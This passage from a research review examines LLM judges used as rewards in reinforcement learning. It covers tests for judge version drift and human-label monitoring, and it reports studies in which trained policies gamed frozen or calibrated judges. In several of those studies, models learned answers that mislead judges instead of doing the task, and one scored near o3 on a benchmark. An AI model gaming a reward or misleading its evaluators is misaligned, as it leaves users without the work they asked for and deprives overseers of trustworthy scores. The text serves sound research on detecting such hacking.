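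A developer who knows when the judge's version changed can use a simpler test. *LLM Judges as Raters* (Sunkavalli, 2026) compared scores for the same student essays before and after five version changes. The changes moved the average score by 19 to 133 points on a 1,000-point scale. A paired t-test on 20 essays detected four of the five changes at least 86% of the time, and detecting the smallest change took about 100 essays. Each test has a false-alarm rate of about 5%, so a developer who ran it every week would have a 93% chance of at least one false alarm in a year if the results were independent.

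### Changes that the average can hide

Both tests check for a shift in the average score, which GRPO cancels if it is the same for every output in a group. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (Zhang and Yang, 2026) reports changes that matter more for training. Two versions of Google's Gemma model gave a pool of research proposals nearly the same average score, but the newer version was harsher on weak proposals and more lenient on strong ones, and 39% of the top-rated 30% changed. A new version of Mistral Small gave 93% of the proposals the same score, although its written comments differed between proposals. Under GRPO, a judge like that would leave most groups tied.

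Zhang and Yang propose an audit of about 200 judge calls on 48 anchors before a new version goes into use. The developer checks three things in order:

1. If more than half of the scores are identical, or the judge barely separates sound proposals from flawed ones, don't use the new version.
2. If the ranking differs more than it does between two runs of the same version, rescore the old outputs or keep the old judge.
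3. If only the level has moved, recalibrate.

The thresholds were set after some of the data had been seen, although the audit later gave plausible diagnoses for two pairs of commercial models. The choice of anchors also matters. The newer Gemma looked clearly harsher on the anchors, by 0.30 standard deviations, but the difference on the wider pool was only 0.11 and could have been due to chance.

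### New outputs and an unchanged judge

Fixed anchors can't reveal that an unchanged judge is wrong about a new kind of output, such as the invented citations described earlier. If the judge rewards those citations, the anchors' scores stay the same, and the main alarm doesn't go off because the judge's scores for the system are rising. Detecting this error requires trusted labels for new outputs.

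Netflix collects such labels for a judge that checks short messages explaining why a viewer might like a title. *The Lifecycle of LLM-as-a-Judge for Large-Scale Recommendation Explanations* (Kong, Tan and colleagues, 2026) describes a weekly sample of about 300 messages, weighted toward newer titles. The sample includes messages that the judge passed at once, passed after revision or rejected. At least three people rate each message, and the majority verdict is the trusted label.

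The judge triggers an alert if it falls more than two standard deviations below the average rater on any of three measures: rejecting bad messages, passing good ones, and giving the right reason for a rejection. Its rubric is then retuned, and humans review the new version before it goes live. If three raters catch 88%, 90% and 92% of the bad messages, the judge must catch at least 86% to avoid an alert. If they catch 70%, 80% and 90%, the limit drops to 60%. Kong and colleagues intend the limit to fall when the messages are hard to judge, but this also means a judge can get much worse without triggering an alert when the raters disagree.

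The judge stayed within the limits throughout a five-week test, so the trigger has not yet been tested in live use. The raters' comments were more informative. They identified messages that met every required criterion but were still confusing, and comparisons between stand-up specials that matched on surface features but ignored differences in cultural context. Such problems may not lower the agreement measures, so the company's writing experts revise the rating guidelines when a problem recurs.

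This takes at least 900 human ratings a week, while Li's anchors need ratings only once. But when agreement falls, weekly samples alone can't show whether the judge or the messages changed. A developer can find out by also having the judge rescore fixed anchors. If the anchor scores are steady while agreement on new messages falls, the likely cause is a change in the messages.

### Using the test during training

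Li's experiments replay stored scores, and Kong and colleagues mention using their judge as a reward only as future work. We can therefore only infer how either check would perform in reinforcement learning.

The closest case involves a simpler loop, where a model chose among 11 prompting strategies according to GPT-4o's verdicts. *A Diagnostic Framework and Multi-Evaluator Audit of Evaluator-Driven Preference Dynamics* (Liu, 2026) reports that preferences learned on one type of task carried over strongly to another in May, but not at all in a June repeat. Liu attributes this to an unannounced update to GPT-4o, but the effect returned in late June through a different intermediary service, so the service may have been the cause. Repeating a fixed set of comparisons in each batch would have helped show whether the judge's verdicts had changed.

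Developers who run a judge on their own machines can keep its weights fixed, so the test would be most useful for judges run by a provider. At one rescoring per five outputs, Li's detection delays of 370 to 498 outputs would amount to about two training steps for Agnihotri and Kapoor's policy, which wrote 256 outputs per step. The developer could then return to a checkpoint from before the change.

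Li's main alarm would be less useful during training because it detects falling scores, and training normally raises them. The anchor test would still detect a judge that became more lenient, because it checks for shifts in both directions.

For GRPO, the anchors should be pairs of outputs to the same prompt, with a trusted label marking the better one. The test could set g to 1 when the judge ranks the pair correctly and 0 when it doesn't. If the original judge ranks 80% of the pairs correctly, q is 0.8, and the same bets would detect a drop in accuracy but not a shift in scores that GRPO cancels.

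Long runs create two further problems. Li's baseline is exact because the original judge's scores are stored, but a live judge may score the same anchor differently each time. The developer must then estimate the baseline, and over enough rescorings even a small error in that estimate could set off a false alarm. The money also tends to shrink while nothing changes, so a late change takes longer to detect. Money that has dropped to 0.1 must grow a thousandfold to reach 100. *Learning to Detect Shifts in Unstructured Data Streams via Monitoring-by-Betting* (2026) describes e-detectors, which combine such bets with classical methods for finding a change point. One of these methods, CUSUM, in effect restarts when the evidence gets too low, although each restart gives a new chance of a false alarm.

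A developer who retrains the judge during the run would also need a new baseline after each update, because the test can't distinguish a deliberate change from an accidental one.

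## Policies that exploit a judge trained on trusted labels

Fixed anchors reveal changes in the judge, but a policy can also exploit a judge that never changes. Developers usually try to rule this out in advance by comparing the judge's verdicts with trusted labels held out from its training. If the verdicts closely match the labels, developers treat the judge as safe to train against. Several research groups have trained policies on judges that would pass this check, and in many runs the reward rose while the trusted score fell.

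### A large judge and its imitators

*Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) used gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight reasoning model from OpenAI, both to supply the trusted labels and to check the results. The researchers trained smaller Qwen3 judges to reproduce its scores on existing responses, then used those judges to train policies with GRPO. They had gpt-oss-120b score the policies' answers at intervals.

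The labels are pointwise scores, given as whole numbers from 0 to 9. The main reasoning judges learned from about 164,000 of them, so this anchor set is large. A model produced all of the labels in it.

The smaller judges are either non-reasoning models with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters, which return a score immediately, or reasoning models with 1.7 to 8 billion, which write out their reasoning first. The reasoning judges were trained first by imitating reasoning written by gpt-oss-120b, then by reinforcement learning with that model's scores as the correct answers.

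Training on the labels raised the 14-billion-parameter non-reasoning judge's agreement, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, from 41.7 to 87.8, which was high enough for use by the usual standard. On this scale, 100 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce.

### Similar agreement, opposite results

The judge used in training gave nearly every final policy a score close to the maximum of 9. The trusted judge's scores for these policies differed greatly depending on which of the two types of judge was used in training.

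With non-reasoning judges, all the policies showed severe reward hacking by the end of training. Larger judges delayed it and led to a higher peak, but none of the four sizes prevented it. Adding a KL penalty didn't help either, at any of four weights from 0.001 to 0.1. With the 4- and 8-billion-parameter reasoning judges, the trusted score kept rising, slowly for the first 700 to 1,000 steps and then much faster. (The 1.7-billion-parameter reasoning judge was too weak for this, and its policies got worse again after a peak.)

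| Judge | Agreement with the trusted judge | Trusted score of the policies |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 14 billion, no reasoning | 87.8 | Ends low |
| 14 billion, no reasoning, with rubrics from the trusted judge | 89.7 | Ends low |
| 4 billion, reasoning, both stages | 85.9 | Keeps rising |
| 8 billion, reasoning, both stages | 89.3 | Keeps rising |
| 4 billion, reasoning, reinforcement learning only | 85.1 | Ends low |
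| 8 billion, reasoning, reinforcement learning only | 86.0 | Ends low |

Agreement doesn't separate the judges that succeeded from those that failed. The judge with the highest agreement in the table failed, while one almost four points lower appeared to succeed. The two 4-billion-parameter reasoning judges differ in agreement by less than a point, but only the one that had imitated the trusted judge's reasoning led to high trusted scores.

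When gpt-oss-120b reasoned briefly before scoring, and the 8-billion-parameter judge learned from those shorter traces, agreement fell to 79.9 and reward hacking was worse. Medium reasoning effort gave better policies than low effort, but on average worse ones than high effort.

### High scores for bad answers

The results so far seem to favour a reasoning judge that learns from a stronger model's reasoning. But Liu, Yu and colleagues inspected more than 100 answers from the Llama policy trained with the 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge, and found that it had learned to consistently mislead the judge instead of doing what users asked. The sudden rise in the trusted score probably marks the point when policies discovered such strategies.

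The trusted judge's instructions already warned it about answers designed to win a high score. The researchers rewrote those instructions several times to target this particular behaviour, but the judge still failed to detect it.

The same kind of answer also did well on Arena-Hard, a benchmark with a different judge (GPT-4.1), different prompts, and pairwise comparisons instead of scores. The table gives win rates against a fixed baseline model, adjusted for style. The second row shows a Llama policy that learned similar tricks when trained on a pairwise version of the reasoning judge.

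| Model | Creative writing | Hard prompts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| o3 | 92.4% | 86.8% |
| Llama, 8 billion, pairwise reasoning judge | 90.8% | 86.2% |
| Llama, 8 billion, pointwise reasoning judge | 89.6% | 39.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 | 85.2% | 55.9% |
| GPT-4.1 | 78.6% | 60.6% |

A developer who looked only at this benchmark would have concluded that a small Llama model could match o3, then one of the strongest models available. Checking results with a second judge is a common safeguard, but it failed here. The second judge, GPT-4.1, also comes from OpenAI and may share some of gpt-oss-120b's weaknesses. The two Qwen policies trained on the pointwise judges didn't reach the same level.

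### Errors that both judges make

A trained judge can err by disagreeing with the trusted judge or by reproducing the trusted judge's mistakes. More labels from the trusted judge reduce only the first kind of error.

Suppose an answer deserves a 2. If the trained judge gives it a 9 and the trusted judge gives it a 2, comparing the scores reveals the error. If both give it a 9, the scores agree even though both are 7 points too high. A policy trained to raise its reward will exploit whichever errors it finds. Training the judge to imitate the trusted judge's reasoning may have removed many of the errors that only the trained judge made, leaving mostly shared errors for the policy to exploit. That would explain why bad answers received high trusted scores, although no experiment tested this directly.

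If so, better agreement can make reward hacking harder to notice. Yang and colleagues detected it in their rubric experiments by tracking the gap between the training judge's scores and those of a stronger judge. In the runs with the best reasoning judges, both scores rose, so that gap would not have revealed any hacking.

This weakens the evidence from other experiments in which a language model provides the trusted scores. In the clinical notes experiment, for example, GPT-5.6 Terra's quality ratings are open to the same doubt as the scores from gpt-oss-120b. An answer key or a program's unit tests can also be wrong, but a persuasive explanation doesn't change their results.

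### Why held-out labels miss the problem

Held-out labels measure a judge's errors on existing outputs, but training generates new outputs and reinforces those the judge scores highly. Suppose one in 100,000 of a policy's answers would mislead the judge into giving a high score. A test set of 1,000 answers from that policy has about a 1% chance of containing at least one. A run with 1,000 steps and 256 answers per step has a 92% chance of producing at least one, even if the policy never changes. That answer is likely to have the largest advantage in its group, so the policy starts to produce more answers like it.

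The fault can be less rare than that. *CriticHack* (2026), which evaluates visual rewards for robots, describes a reward model whose average accuracy did not reveal its errors on the outcomes that optimisation makes more common.

Agreement is still somewhat useful for comparing judges of the same kind. In Liu, Yu and colleagues' non-reasoning runs, policies took longer to exploit larger judges. Two other studies show that agreement is much less reliable for comparing judges that learned in different ways.

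*Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (Raychev, Lile and Rafailov, 2026) used a similar design for creative writing. Its trusted judge, a Qwen3 model with 32 billion parameters, learned from Reddit votes on human-written stories and agreed with 79% of held-out votes. This judge relabelled about 21,800 pairs of stories, and smaller judges learned from its preferences. At every size, reasoning judges agreed with the trusted judge more than non-reasoning ones did. But in online DPO, which draws new pairs from the current policy, policies trained with non-reasoning judges reached the higher peak rating in seven of eight matched settings. Their average lead was 126 Elo points, or a win rate of about 67% on the usual scale.

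More training on the same labels could also make a judge worse as a reward. One reasoning judge reached 79.2% agreement after 250 training steps and 82.3% after 300, but the earlier version trained the better policy.

This seems to contradict Liu, Yu and colleagues, but the two studies trained their judges differently. Raychev and colleagues trained their reasoning judges by reinforcement learning alone, and judges trained that way also failed in Liu, Yu and colleagues' study. Raychev and colleagues also note that their trusted judge gives its verdict without reasoning, so it may share more preferences with the non-reasoning judges than with the reasoning ones. When a different Qwen3 model compared the best outputs from two of the settings, it preferred those from the non-reasoning judge's setting in only 42 of 80 cases.

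High trusted ratings were again a poor indicator of quality. In one setting, 94% of the stories from the non-reasoning judge's best policy began with the same line.

*From Accuracy to Robustness* (Huang, Zeng et al., 2025) found a similar mismatch in maths, even though its judges could compare each answer with the correct one. The judges rechecked answers that a rule-based checker had rejected. Training a 1.5-billion-parameter judge to do this raised the share of correct answers it recognised from 49% to 62%, and a smaller share of the answers it accepted were wrong. Yet a policy trained with this judge averaged 55.6% across six benchmarks at its best checkpoint, compared with 57.3% for one trained with the original judge. The policy had found patterns that the trained judge wrongly accepted.

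In that study, judges that answered directly were harder to fool than judges that reasoned first. Liu, Yu and colleagues found the opposite, so reasoning alone evidently doesn't protect a judge from being fooled.

### A calibrated judge that was still exploited

These judges learned from outputs that the policy hadn't written. Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, instead corrected each judge's scores using labelled answers from the policies themselves. The correction was Platt scaling, fitted to 2,000 answers from each of two small Qwen2.5 policies, all marked right or wrong by an answer key. Wang then froze the correction and trained the policies with GRPO on grade-school maths problems. The judges never had access to the answer key.

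The table shows results for the policy with 0.5 billion parameters on 200 held-out problems. The second column is the chance, before training, that the judge scored a random correct answer above a random wrong one.

| Judge | Ranks the correct answer higher | Answers accepted, start → step 150 | Answers correct, start → step 150 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OLMo-2, 1 billion | 76% | 62% → 100% | 33% → 2% |
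| Qwen2.5, 1.5 billion | 74% | 68% → 100% | 33% → 9% |
| Qwen2.5, 3 billion | 84% | 57% → 91% | 33% → 25% |
| OLMo-2, 7 billion | 83% | 59% → 94% | 33% → 21% |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 84% | 60% → 88% | 33% → 30% |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion | 89% | 47% → 58% | 33% → 33% |

Every judge in the table accepted more answers as training went on, while the policy stayed the same or got worse. Most of the mistakes the judges accepted were ordinary, such as a fluent solution with a wrong final sum.

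Flat accuracy alone would prove little for this policy, because it made no clear gain even when trained on the answer key. A larger policy, with 1.5 billion parameters, gives a cleaner comparison because training on the answer key raised its accuracy by 5.4 points (95% interval 1.3 to 9.6). When it was trained with the best judge instead, its accuracy started and ended at 61%, while the share of its answers that the judge accepted rose from 66% to 78%.

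Calibration could not have prevented this exploitation, because Platt scaling doesn't change how the judge ranks answers. The judge's ranking ability mattered more. Across Wang's 12 combinations of judge and policy, judges that ranked answers better at the start tended to be fooled less by the end (a rank correlation of −0.69). This helps explain why Agnihotri and Kapoor's frozen correction kept working for 100 steps, since their judge was much larger and ranked correct answers above wrong ones about 96% of the time. Wang's models are small, and stronger judges might take longer to fool. Each combination also had only two to four runs.

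### Limiting how far a judge can push an agent

Calibration can have a different use when the agent's weights stay fixed and only its preferences among strategies change, as in the loop that Liu studied. If the judge's verdict is only a win or a loss, a 60% preference changes the agent as much as a 99% preference. Weighting each update by the judge's calibrated probability gives less certain verdicts less influence.

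A small experiment in June 2026 compared the two kinds of update, with DeepSeek-V4-Pro as the agent and GLM-5.2 as the judge. Calibrated updates reduced a coefficient for the judge's influence on the agent's preferences by 20% to 49%, and a measure of the distance between distributions of strategies by 45% to 67%. A control with equal step sizes for wins and losses indicated that the reduction didn't come from treating wins and losses more evenly.

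The sample size was only five, and each was tested under both conditions. Smaller updates would also weaken the influence of a perfectly accurate judge, so less influence doesn't mean the agent's preferences are better. And since no weights changed, the result can't show how calibrated probabilities would affect a policy that learns to write outputs the judge overrates.

### Too few labels, the wrong outputs or old labels

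Supporters of calibrating judges with trusted labels could reply that these failures reflect poor use of the labels. There may have been too few labels, they may have covered the wrong outputs, or they may have needed replacing as the policy changed. The experiments with trained policies test only part of this reply.

| Study | Trusted labels | Labelled outputs | New labels during training |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
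| Liu, Yu and colleagues | About 164,000 scores from a larger model | Existing responses | None |
| Raychev and colleagues | About 21,800 preferences from a larger model | Human-written stories | None |
| Wang | 4,000 right-or-wrong labels from an answer key | The policies' starting outputs | None |

None of these studies varied the number of labels while holding everything else fixed. Still, a shortage of labels seems unlikely to explain the failures that occurred with 164,000 labels, about 160 times as many as Agnihotri and Kapoor used.

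A more serious objection concerns which outputs were labelled. Wang tested one version of this objection by labelling the policies' own starting outputs, and the judges still failed. But those labels could adjust only two parameters of a correction that preserves the judge's rankings. None of these studies retrained the judge on labels for the outputs an optimised policy would favour, which are the outputs that envelope sampling labels.

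No study tested refreshed labels either. Liu, Yu and colleagues recommend updating judges as training reveals new weaknesses, but their results suggest that this would work only if the new labels were accurate. In the non-reasoning runs, gpt-oss-120b gave low scores to outputs from late in training, so adding those scores to the smaller judge's training data could have corrected it. In the run with the misleading answers, gpt-oss-120b would have given many of those answers high scores, and retraining on them would have reinforced the smaller judge's mistake.

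For that second failure, new labels help only if they come from a source the policy hasn't learned to mislead. A few can be enough, because the misleading answers appeared so consistently that a person who read ten of them would almost certainly have noticed.
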